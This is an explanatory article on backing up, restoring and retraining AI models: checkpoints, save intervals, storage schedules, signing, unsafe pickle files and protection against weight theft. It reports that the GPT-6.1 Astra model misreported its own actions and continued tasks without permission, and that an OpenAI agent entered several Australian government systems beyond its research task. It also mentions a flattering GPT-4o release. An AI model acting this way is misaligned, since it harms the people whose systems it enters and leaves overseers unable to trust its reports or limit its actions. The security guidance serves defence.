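# Restoring or retraining an AI system from backup after a failure

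## What a backup of an AI system contains and what it can restore

A backup of an AI system is a copy of some or all of its parts that the developer stores separately, so that it survives if the working system fails. The most important part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training. Together with the code that runs them, the weights determine how the model responds. They are ordinary computer files, so a developer can copy them exactly, store them for years and load them again. The question is whether a developer can undo a failure by going back to a secure copy of the trained model.

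A backup can only partly undo a failure. It lets the developer restore the model as it was on the day it was saved, which removes any fault that arose later but keeps any fault already in the weights. Restoring the model also doesn't reverse its effects on anything outside it, such as an email that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) has already sent.

Two versions of GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free tier, show how much the date of a backup can affect what it restores. OpenAI released one version on 7 October 2026 and followed it with another, dated 29 October, that was meant to be briefer and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the newer version made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out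 of 100. OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users. If the change worked as intended, restoring the earlier version would recover some accuracy but also bring back the flattery.

### The stages of training

Developers build a language model in stages. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' openness, counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage (its criteria are reproduced in *What Carries Forward?*, 2026). The first and longest stage produces the base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant or agent. The later stages, together called post-training, shape its behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement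 learning, it writes its own responses to prompts, the developer rates them with a set of reward signals, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely. Small changes to those signals can alter a model's manner considerably, and OpenAI suspects that one such change contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that it rolled back in April 2025.

Most companies keep the copies from these stages private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes those of its Olmo 3 models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of a mix that included long documents. Post-training added supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers),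 and reinforcement learning. The institute released the model at the end of every stage, along with the checkpoints in between. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, or of the weights and everything else the training program was holding, at one moment of training.

Saved checkpoints can form a family tree. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses thirteen 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 checkpoints, made up of one base model and twelve descendants. Three descendants belong to a line that reasons at length before answering, three belong to a line that answers directly, and six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If a fault entered the direct-answer line during direct preference optimization (DPO), the base model and the fine-tuned model from before DPO would both be free of it, and the developer could restart from either. For the 32-billion-weight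 reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues put the base stages at about 47 days and post-training at about 9, so a developer who had kept only the finished model would face far more work than one who had also kept the base.

### Four kinds of copy

"Backup" can refer to at least four things: the weights, the training state, the source code, and the data with its records. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's previous models, lists most of these in one release: weights, full training data, code and recipes, logs, and thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Few developers publish such a list, and a promise to "keep the model" may cover only one of these items.

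With a model's weights, a developer can put the model back in service, study it, or use it as the starting point for new training. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make them available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through a full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commitment covers the weights and a written report on each model, but does not mention training state, code or data. It therefore allows an old model to be brought back, but is much less useful for repairing one.

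Weights may not run on their own. They are long arrays of numbers, and a program has to put each array in the right place in the right network. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Olmo-core, the Allen Institute's training software, the saved file and the program that loads it must match in the name, shape, role and order of every array. The program can spread the same arrays over a different number of chips, but changing the number or width of the layers requires converting the model itself. Serving software must also match the saved file. It also needs the model's tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces. With the wrong tokenizer, the weights may load without an error and produce nonsense.

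The training state is the weights plus whatever else the training program needs to resume from the same point. It is much bigger than the weights alone. For a model with 166.7 billion weights, Tao and colleagues measured a checkpoint of 1,863 gibibytes, of which the weights took up 621. Almost all the rest belonged to the optimizer, the part of the program that calculates how far to move each weight at each step. This optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (which indicate the direction to move the weight to reduce error) and one of their squares. The weight and its two averages take four bytes each, for a total of 12. The position in the data, the state of the random-number generator, the step counters and the settings together take up about 0.04 gibibytes.

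Leaving the optimizer's averages out of a backup saves space but can make a resumed run unstable. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) calls them essential to a successful restart, and *LLMTailor* (2026) warns of large spikes or noisy updates when a run continues without them. Adam sets each step by dividing the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. If both averages restart from zero, the first ratio is plus or minus one for practically every weight, so the weight moves by the full learning rate however weak its gradient. A new stage of training ordinarily starts with a fresh optimizer and a learning rate that rises slowly from near zero, which softens the effect. Weights saved at the end of a stage are therefore usually enough to begin the next, but a run that stops in the middle of a stage needs its full training state.

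A developer who has the source code but not the weights must pay to train the model again. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-weight reasoning model cost $2.75 million, based on 1,024 processors running for 56 days at $2 per hour each. That excludes most of the research behind the training recipe, which they did on smaller models. The retrained model would also differ from the original, because small differences in hardware and random numbers grow over a long run. A public code release is a poor substitute for an internal copy because it may differ from the code the developer used. Under the criteria in *What Carries Forward?*, the transparency index gives credit for released code even when the two differ.

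The rest of the backup is the data (texts, examples, prompts and reward settings) and records of where each item came from, how the developer filtered it and when the model saw it. A developer can't produce a model from these without code and computing power. They are useful mainly for diagnosis, because a developer has to find the cause of a fault before removing it. The search can be long. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 upstream artifacts, such as datasets and other models, behind Olmo 3 Instruct, the direct-answer model, in chains up to eight steps deep. The count is a minimum because it includes only artifacts that could be found through upstream documentation.

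Some of those artifacts are outside the developer's control. *Model Maps* (2026) finds that Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute calls fully open, depends in part on other companies' closed models. For example, the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct includes pairs of answers that a GPT model judged. The institute has no copy of that model, so if the vendor withdraws it, the institute can still train on the saved pairs but cannot produce new ones in the same way.

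### Rolling back, resuming and retraining

Restoring an AI system means bringing any saved copy of it back into use. In the simplest case, developers load an identical copy onto new machines. They also use saved copies in three other ways.

Rolling back means replacing the version in service with an earlier released version. It involves no training, so it requires only the earlier weights and the code that serves them. Resuming means continuing an interrupted training run from its latest sound checkpoint, which requires the training state, the training code and the data the run has not yet used. Retraining means going back to an earlier checkpoint and repeating the training with the fault removed. It also requires code and data, plus records that show what the fault was and when it entered the training.

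Resuming and retraining both start a training run from a saved file, but they call for opposite choices of file. After a crash, the developer wants the newest sound checkpoint, because any work done since the save is lost. The newest checkpoint is probably the worst choice after a training fault, since the fault has affected it the most. Resuming from a slightly older checkpoint doesn't help if the data is unchanged, because the program returns to the saved position in the data and trains on the same bad examples again.

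| Failure | Act that fits | What the developer needs | What the act leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or broken hardware | Resume the training run; for a model in service, load the same version on new machines | Latest training state, code and data; or weights and serving code | Work since the last save |
| A bad update | Roll back | Weights and serving code of an earlier release | Effects on users while the update was live |
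| Corrupted or tampered files | Load a clean copy of the same version; if none exists, roll back, or resume from an earlier sound checkpoint | A copy that the error or the intruder did not reach | The weakness that let the damage happen |
| A training fault found late | Retrain from before the fault | Earlier checkpoint, code, data and records | Good training done after the fault, which the developer must repeat |
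| Harmful actions by the model | Stop the model; then roll back if an earlier version lacks the behaviour, or retrain if none does | Depends on the cause | The harm itself |

The case for backups is strongest in the first row. Hardware failures are routine in large training runs, and *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report of failures as often as every 45 minutes. The base stages of Olmo 3 took 47 days, including the time for resuming after crashes. But *LayerCheck* studies one kind of failure, in which the job stops unexpectedly and the developer restores it from files on disk. The developer doesn't have to work out when the problem began or whether the saved files contain it.

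An intruder may alter the files unnoticed, and the developer may then copy the altered version into backups for weeks. Saved states still help with the investigation. *Goku* (2025), a report on a family of video-generating models, gives tracing problems, including malicious attacks, as one reason to keep states that a developer can reload. An engineer can repeat a stretch of training from an earlier state and see whether the same result appears. This check works only if the earlier state is clean.

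A fault found late is harder to fix from a backup, because the faulty version is the one the developer set out to train. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays two faults described by the Wall Street Journal. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. A perfect backup of the model would preserve both faults, and there was no release to roll back. If OpenAI wants the model's improvements without these faults, it has to correct the weights by further training, or return to a checkpoint that lacks the faults and train differently from there.

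An OpenAI agent was supposed to research Australian government spending on health. On 18 June 2026, according to the Australian prime minister's account in UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*, it logged into a Medicare statistics service and then gained access to three more government systems. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* mentions similar entries into US federal portals. Restoring an older set of weights might have made a repeat of these harmful actions less likely, but it would not have closed the agent's access to those systems or told the Australian government, which learned of the incident almost three months later.

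### Legitimate use of a backup

Anyone who holds the files needed for a recovery can also run the model. A restore is legitimate when the people doing it are entitled to the copy, the organisation has authorised their purpose, and they record what they restored and why. A thief is not entitled to the copy, and even a developer's entitlement may be limited by copyright, contract or privacy law. An engineer with valid access who runs a withdrawn model for a private project lacks an authorised purpose. Legitimacy can depend on purpose even when the people and the files are the same. For example, engineers may have good reason to load GPT-6.1 Astra on an isolated machine to find out where its faults came from, but no authority to offer it to customers.

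The record matters most in an emergency, when a tired team may restore an old version at night without writing down which one. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to let concerns about honesty or reliability block a launch even if the measured results looked good. That promise was about new versions, but a restored version reaches the same users and may lack fixes made since, so there is at least as much reason for a named person to approve it.

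## Deciding what to save and how often

Developers need two saving schedules because recovering from a crash requires a recent copy, while returning to a point before a fault requires an older one. They can delete crash-recovery copies once newer ones are complete. They may have to keep copies meant for undoing faults for months or years, along with the software and records needed to use them.

### What a full checkpoint contains

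A full checkpoint holds the whole training state, including small items such as the step count and the position in the data. If any part is missing, the program may still run without anyone noticing the gap, but training will continue differently than it would have without the crash. For example, a run may raise the learning rate to a level meant for the start of training if it loses its step count, or repeat some texts and skip others if it loses its place in the data.

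*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which every batch of data must go through training exactly once. The system divides about 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. Every 100 steps, one group saves the weights and optimizer values, which are the same in all groups. The system records each group's place in the data at every step, which adds little overhead because the file is very small.

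The size of a checkpoint depends on what it includes. Developers commonly run models with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each, so the weights of a one-trillion-weight model fill 2 terabytes (TB). Training usually adds three 32-bit numbers for each weight. One is a master copy of the weight, kept because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit number, and the other two are averages used by the Adam optimizer. That makes 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB. A program can leave out the 16-bit copy and recompute it from the master copy, which leaves the 12 bytes per weight that Tao and colleagues measured.

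Other measured sizes fall within this range. Sun and colleagues report that a full checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights, takes up 106.6 gigabytes (GB), or 14 bytes per weight. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which describes training a 102-billion-weight model on 504 GPUs, reports 1,295 GB per save, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

### How often to save

A developer who saves too often wastes time on saving, and one who saves too rarely has to repeat more training after each crash. The Young–Daly rule gives the interval that balances the two costs:

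interval = √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)

According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), Young proposed the formula as a first approximation and Daly later refined it to include recovery time. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let T be the interval, S the time for which each save stops training, M the mean time between failures and R the time to restart. Between one failure and the next, the program saves M/T times, which takes MS/T. A failure falls on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys T/2 of work. The total time lost per failure is therefore:

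L = MS/T + T/2 + R

The loss is smallest when its derivative with respect to T, −MS/T² + 1/2, is zero, which gives T = √(2SM). The restart time R doesn't affect the best interval because each failure requires one restart whatever the interval. At the best interval, the time spent on saving equals the expected loss of work. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the formula is a good approximation for any statistical pattern of failures, as long as the time between them is long compared with the time to save and recover.

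Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, or an average of one every 186 minutes. If we assume that each save stopped training for one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. The run would lose about 5% of its time to saving and another 5% to repeating work after interruptions.

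More recent failure rates vary with cluster size. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster, that is an interruption about every 156 minutes. Each server failed less often than in 2024, but there were twice as many servers. For 100,000 GPUs, they give one failure every 18 minutes. This figure is best treated as approximate, because they call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and it is nearly three times the rate extrapolated from the smaller job. Lablup's much smaller cluster had one failure every 56 hours.

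| Training run | GPUs | Mean time between failures | Best interval if a save takes one minute | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (historical) | up to 16,384 | 186 minutes | 19 minutes | 10% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, recurring job | about 32,000 | about 156 minutes | 18 minutes | 11% |
| Salpekar and colleagues, larger cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes | 33% |
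| Lablup | 504 | 56 hours | 82 minutes | 2% |

A developer doesn't need to match the best interval exactly. An interval k times as long as the best one multiplies the time lost by (k + 1/k)/2, so doubling the interval adds only 25%. In the main phase of the run that Lablup studied, a save took about 18 seconds and the best interval was 45 minutes. The team saved every 134 minutes and lost about 2.2% of its time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. In a later phase, it saved every 82 minutes when the best interval was 58, and lost only 0.1 percentage points more than the minimum.

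On the largest clusters, restarting takes more time away from training than saving does. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting all 100,000 GPUs took about 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 44% of the time would go to useful training. Their system therefore restarts only the group with the failed GPU. That group copies the current state from a healthy group while the others continue. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the delay per failure to 3 minutes, which would raise useful training time to 80%. The program still writes a checkpoint to disk about every 33 minutes in case everything has to restart. Only the disk copy counts as a backup, because the live groups all take in every update, including harmful ones.

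### Making each save cheaper

The S in the formula covers only the time that training is paused. Asynchronous saving shortens this pause by stopping training only while each GPU copies its state into its server's ordinary memory. Training then continues while the server writes that copy to storage. On large systems, according to Saxena and colleagues, the pause typically lasts seconds and the background work takes several minutes. In the Llama 3 example, cutting the pause from a minute to 5 seconds would reduce the best interval from 19 minutes to under 6, and the time lost from 10% to 3%.

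The background write still limits how often a developer can save, because one write should finish before the next begins. A crash during the write also leaves an incomplete file, so the program must keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete. Storage can be slow even when it is running well below its maximum write speed. During saves on the cluster that Lablup studied, the average write request took 2.03 seconds, including 1.89 seconds in a queue, while the storage ran at 16% of its maximum write speed. Most saves involved at least 50 servers writing at once. The measurements don't show where the queue formed, so it is unclear whether faster storage would have helped.

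Another option is to save less data. LayerCheck, built by Sun and colleagues, saves layers separately because they change at different speeds during post-training. After each step, it divides the average change in a layer's weights by their average size and adds the result to a running total for that layer. When the total reaches a threshold, normally 0.001, LayerCheck saves the layer with its optimizer values and resets the total. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a crash, it combines the newest copy of every layer into a complete checkpoint and continues from the next step.

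The combined checkpoint mixes layers from different steps, so it doesn't match the model at any point in training. This did little harm in the tests. After three deliberate crashes in one run, the final loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) differed from that of an uninterrupted run by 0.54%. While fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, LayerCheck wrote 1,205 GB, compared with 19,259 GB for LowDiff, which records only the changes at each step, and 180,367 GB for saving the full state at every step. Across three models, LayerCheck used up to 22.6 times less storage than LowDiff and finished training up to 1.31 times as fast.

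Those savings come from a stress test in which every system had to save at every step. Sun and colleagues instead compared LayerCheck's recovery time with that of full saves every 106 steps. At that rate, ordinary saving would have written 16 checkpoints, totaling about 1,700 GB, and LayerCheck would have saved only about 30% of the storage. The tests also covered only supervised fine-tuning of models with up to 7 billion weights, on a single server with eight GPUs. Even if the method works at a larger scale, a mixed checkpoint is poorly suited to long-term storage because it doesn't correspond to any one point in training.

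### Resuming reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to resume because two sets of machines hold different states. The learner updates the weights, and the rollout workers use a recent copy of those weights to write responses or carry out tasks, which the learner then trains on. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two can fall out of step after a crash. If the learner crashes at step 50 and its latest checkpoint is from step 40, the rollout workers still have weights from around step 50. Their responses no longer match the restored learner, and training on them would distort the results. The developer has to return the workers to step 40 too and generate ten steps of responses again, which is slow because generating responses takes about 80% of the time in post-training for reasoning.

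Chen and colleagues recommend saving the learner at every step. This would be wasteful in base training, where a step can take only seconds, but a reinforcement-learning step can last minutes or hours. They report that each save causes a pause of under 5 seconds, less than 1% of a ten-minute step. Their system, RobustRL, also avoids restarting the whole job after a failure. If one of the learner's machines fails, all of the learner's machines restart, but the rollout workers can keep running. If a rollout machine fails, the system restarts or replaces only that machine. They tested RobustRL on 256 GPUs with frequent deliberate failures. It spent over 80% of the time on useful training, compared with 60% for a system that restarted everything, though the whole run finished only 8.4 to 17.4% sooner.

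Letting the workers continue also preserves work that model checkpoints don't contain. An agent may be halfway through fixing a program in a sandbox (an isolated computer environment), with files changed and tests running. If the whole job restarts, the agent loses this work unless the developer has saved the sandbox separately. RobustRL doesn't remove this risk completely, because a failure in one of the machines that hand out tasks still restarts the whole job.

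*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the learner's own checkpoint needs the training state and a record of which data it has used. The survey describes one system, WeChat-YATT, that saves the two asynchronously and can resume on a different number of GPUs. WeChat-YATT also tries to make an extra save when the company needs the GPUs back for its online services. A planned interruption like this need not lose any training progress, provided the save finishes in time.

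### Which checkpoints to keep

Developers need to keep older checkpoints because some errors go unnoticed at first. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions to numerical faults, including silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error. Tracing the causes took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. A run that saves every 20 minutes makes 72 checkpoints a day, so if the program keeps only the last few, all of them may be corrupt by the time anyone notices the error. Saxena and colleagues advise keeping more than one checkpoint even when detection is fast, because an error detected during a save makes the newest copy unusable.

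Some teams keep many checkpoints. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 65-billion-weight model for which the developers saved 360 checkpoints. These would fill 47 TB at 2 bytes per weight, or 328 TB at 14 bytes. On the cluster that Lablup studied, storage use grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoints. Keeping all 523 checkpoints saved in that period would have taken 677 TB, so the team probably kept most of them.

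A developer can keep far less and still be able to return to an earlier version. The schedule below is a proposal for a one-trillion-weight model with 60 days of base training, six training stages in total (as in Olmo 3) and four releases. The 20-minute interval is roughly that of the Llama 3 example, and a developer would replace it with one based on its own failure rate.

| When to save | What to save | How long to keep it | Copies held | Storage |
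|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 20 minutes | Full training state | Until three newer copies are complete | 3 | 42 TB |
| Every day | Full training state | Two weeks | 14 | 196 TB |
| Every week | Full training state | One year after release | 8 | 112 TB |
| End of each stage | Full training state | Permanently | 6 | 84 TB |
| Each release | Weights and serving software | Permanently | 4 | 8 TB |

The total is 442 TB. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it costs about $8,800 a month, falling to about $1,800 once the temporary copies expire. Keeping every 20-minute checkpoint from the 60 days would take about 60,000 TB and cost $1.2 million a month. These figures cover one copy of each file. Storing a second copy elsewhere doubles the cost and gives a thief another target.

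The schedule also determines how much work a failure can destroy. The most work an organisation is willing to lose, measured in time, is called its recovery point objective. Here that is about 20 minutes for an ordinary crash. If the developer discovers a training fault within two weeks, it can restore a daily copy made no more than a day before the fault began. If it discovers the fault later, the most recent sound copy may date from up to a week before the fault. A developer who expects to find faults late should therefore keep more weekly copies, even if that means keeping fewer daily ones.

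Weights alone are usually enough to start the next stage of training, but the schedule keeps the full state at the end of each stage so the developer can also extend that stage. For reinforcement learning, where the learner may save at every step, the developer can keep the checkpoints from the last few steps, one checkpoint per day and the final one. Every permanent copy should be a complete checkpoint from a single step.

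### What to save with the weights

The same weights can behave differently with different software or instructions. Someone may change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, without changing a file name such as "version 4". To restore the system users had on a given day, the developer needs a record that links the weights to the exact version of everything listed below.

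| Item | What it does | What can go wrong with the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Defines the network and how to train and run it | The weights fail to load, or training proceeds differently |
| Container | Packages the code with the software libraries it needs | The program fails to start or gives slightly different numbers |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into numbered pieces | The model produces nonsense |
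| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | An older model receives instructions for tools it can't use |
| Safety classifiers | Screen requests and answers for dangerous content | The filters miss harmful answers or block harmless ones |
| Reward functions | Score responses in reinforcement learning | Retraining encourages different behaviour |
| Data manifest | Lists the data files, their versions and their order | The developer can't find or remove the bad data |
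| Evaluation results | Record how the model performed in tests | The developer can't tell whether the restored model works as before |

The container deserves particular care because identical code can produce different numbers. To find faulty servers, Salpekar and colleagues repeated the same training on many machines and compared the resulting checkpoints. For the comparison to work, they had to fix the order of the data, switch off some speed optimisations and force a mathematics library to use the same method every time. Developers don't usually do this in ordinary training, and a different library version can add further differences.

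A container may also stop working as hardware changes. Lablup describes a team that had failures on newly released Nvidia B200 GPUs because one component didn't yet support the Nvidia software version the chips needed. A developer who restores an old container on new chips could have the same problem, so the record should include the hardware and drivers the model last ran on.

In reinforcement learning, the data manifest should include the prompts, the responses the model wrote during training, and the score each response received. The developer can't count on producing the same responses again, because they depended on the weights at that step and on random choices. Without these records, it is hard to work out which rewarded responses taught the model a bad habit.

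Evaluation results are of little use without a record of the conditions that produced them. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites research by Hochlehnert and others showing that reasoning scores change with prompt formatting, software and the settings that control how the model chooses its words. If a restored model scores two points lower than before, the developer needs the original settings to tell whether the model or the test has changed. The developer should also keep the model's answers to individual questions. The survey cites Harmon and others, who found that a model's overall score can stay steady even when it gets questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

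## Protecting backups from tampering, loss and theft

A single copy is a weak backup, because one fire, storage failure or mistaken delete command can destroy it. Each extra copy makes a total loss less likely, but it also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. A thief can run a stolen model without the developer's safety classifiers, and the developer cannot patch that copy or roll it back.

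### Weighing loss against theft

Suppose, for illustration, that each backup copy has a 5% chance of failing and a 1% chance of being stolen in any year, independently of the others. The developer loses the model only if every copy fails, so with n copies the chance of loss is 0.05ⁿ. A thief needs only one copy, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about n% when n is small.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
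|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 3.94% |

A second copy cuts the chance of loss by 4.75 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by 0.99, so it is worth keeping unless a theft would cost at least about five times as much as a loss. A third copy cuts the chance of loss by only 0.24 points and raises the chance of theft by another 0.98, so it is worth keeping only if a loss would cost over four times as much as a theft. The Allen Institute publishes its weights, so theft would not harm it and it can keep as many copies as it likes. For a company with a secret model, a theft could easily cost more than training a replacement for a lost one.

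The loss figures apply only if the copies fail independently, and copies that share credentials don't. Suppose one administrator's account can delete every copy, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone misuses it. The chance of losing all three copies is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³, or 1.01%. That is about 80 times the figure in the table, and adding a fourth copy barely changes it. Copies in the same building, or on storage systems with the same software bug, can also fail together.

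If one account can read every copy of a backup, extra copies add little risk of theft, because a thief who controls that account gains nothing more from a second copy. Giving each copy its own administrators protects against loss but creates more accounts that a thief could use. Encryption eases this conflict because administrators can look after a copy without being able to read it.

### Signing and verifying checkpoints

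A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, when a developer signs a model, the software writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of every file, then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recalculate the hashes and compare them with those in the manifest.

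Hashes alone catch accidental damage, such as from a failing disk or an incomplete upload, but not tampering by an intruder who can change a file and then replace the hash stored beside it. The signature catches this tampering unless the intruder also has the private key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a common specification for these signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a way to check that models are authentic and have not been tampered with. OpenSSF's software handles models of any format or size and accepts ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a system that links signatures to login identities. With Sigstore, the person checking a model names the expected signer, and the software tests the signature against that identity (Sigstore,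 *Taming the Wild West of ML*). This is useful in a recovery because the engineer who restores a model may never have met the team that saved it.

The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists it as alpha software, so a developer who signs permanent backups with it should archive the tool as well. Google (2025), which helped build the tool, wants training software to sign and verify models automatically. Google also plans to extend signing to datasets, and expects the resulting records to make it possible to automate much of the response to a compromise.

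The program should sign each checkpoint while saving it. It can hash the copy in each server's memory before writing it to storage, since a hash of the stored file would match even if the write had introduced an error. Hashing need not slow training. If 50 servers each hash 2 GB per second, a 14 TB checkpoint takes 140 seconds, well within a 20-minute saving interval.

If the training cluster signs checkpoints automatically, an intruder who controls the cluster can sign altered ones. A second signature, which release staff add from a separate system after testing the model, makes it harder for the intruder to deploy an altered model.

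The engineer should verify the backup after transferring it to the machine that will load the model, so that no one can swap the file between the check and the restore. The engineer also needs to compare the manifest with the record of the version they meant to restore. Otherwise an intruder could substitute an old release that has a known weakness but still carries a valid signature.

A valid signature doesn't show that the model is sound. In the training job at Meta where 32 weights jumped, a checkpoint saved after the jump would have passed every hash check. A signed copy of GPT-6.1 Astra would also pass, despite its faults.

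### Checkpoint files that run code

Files in some checkpoint formats can run code when a program opens them. The best known of these formats is pickle, a general format for saving Python objects, which the PyTorch training software has long used for checkpoints. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker can therefore write a checkpoint that copies passwords or deletes files as soon as an engineer loads it. Engineers should check the signature before opening the file, even to inspect it, because opening it may run the attack.

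Safetensors, a format from the AI company Hugging Face, avoids this problem by storing only data, so the loader has no instructions to carry out. A short header lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the raw numbers follow. PyTorch also has a restricted loading mode that rebuilds only arrays and a few other approved types from a pickle file. This mode is much safer than ordinary loading, but it depends on the loader correctly rejecting everything else.

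Switching to safetensors takes some extra work for a full training state. The optimizer's averages are arrays and fit the format easily, but the settings and step counters must be stored elsewhere, such as in a plain text file. Developers with old pickle archives can convert them on a machine that has no network connection or credentials, check that the arrays match, and sign the new files.

A safe format such as safetensors stops a weights file from running malicious code when it is loaded, but the weights themselves can still be poisoned. Some models also need their own Python code to run, and that code can be malicious even if the weights file is safe.

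### Preventing deletion

Write-once storage prevents any account from changing or deleting a file before a set date. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from a group of government agencies, recommends it for backups and especially for logs. This storage stops a faulty clean-up script, an angry employee or an extortionist from destroying the copies. It doesn't stop anyone from reading them, and it preserves corrupt checkpoints as well as good ones. Some systems also let a top administrator switch the lock off, which defeats much of its purpose.

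It makes more sense to lock only the daily, weekly and permanent copies, because locking every checkpoint would be expensive. Under the schedule proposed earlier, locking every 20-minute checkpoint for two weeks would mean storing 1,008 of them, or about 14,100 TB, compared with 196 TB for the daily copies alone.

Locks can also hinder a developer who needs to delete a model, for example to comply with the law. The same guidance recommends planning for the irretrievable deletion of models and keys. If each backup is encrypted with its own key, the developer can leave the lock in place and make the backup unreadable by destroying every copy of its key.

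An offline copy, on drives or tapes with no network connection, survives even if an intruder takes over every online system. But someone could still steal the drives or tapes, and the copy is only as recent as the last time staff connected them. A developer who makes offline copies weekly could lose up to a week of training if every other copy were lost. A separately administered copy stays online, so it can be much more recent. The main system's administrators have no access to it, but anyone who steals the credentials of its own administrators could get in.

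### Controlling who can read the weights

A thief can't read an encrypted backup without the key, so the key must be stored somewhere else, under different administrators. Losing the key is as bad as losing every copy of the backup, so the developer has to back up the key too, although each extra copy of the key is another that could be stolen.

Splitting the key reduces the risks of both loss and theft. With a method called secret sharing, the developer can divide a key among five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. Suppose each person has a 5% chance per year of losing their share and a 1% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others. The chance that at least three people lose their shares, and the developer loses the key, is 0.12% per year, compared with 5% for a single key holder. The chance that a thief gets three shares is about 0.001%,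 compared with 1%. The benefit disappears if all five people keep their shares in the same password manager.

Encrypting backups doesn't protect a model in use, because the chips normally need the unencrypted weights to do their calculations. An intruder who gets into the machines that serve the model can get the weights without touching the backups.

Requiring two people to approve each reading or deletion of a backup stops a dishonest employee, or an intruder with one employee's login, from acting alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, requires at least one approver for operations on weights to come from the most closely vetted staff. It also repeats advice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to consider rotating the approvers, which makes collusion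 harder. Two people can still conspire, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it.

This kind of approval is too slow for crash recovery. A cluster that fails every 18 minutes would need 80 approvals a day. The developer can instead keep short-lived copies inside the training cluster, where the job can read them without approval, and require approval only for the long-term store. The developer can also let the training job add files to that store but not read or delete any.

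Access logs may be the only way to discover a theft, although they don't block anything. According to SecurityWeek, a skilled thief can copy weights without altering the original file, so every hash and signature still matches. But a log may show that an account read 2 TB in the middle of the night. An intruder who controls the log can erase that entry, so the log needs its own write-once storage.

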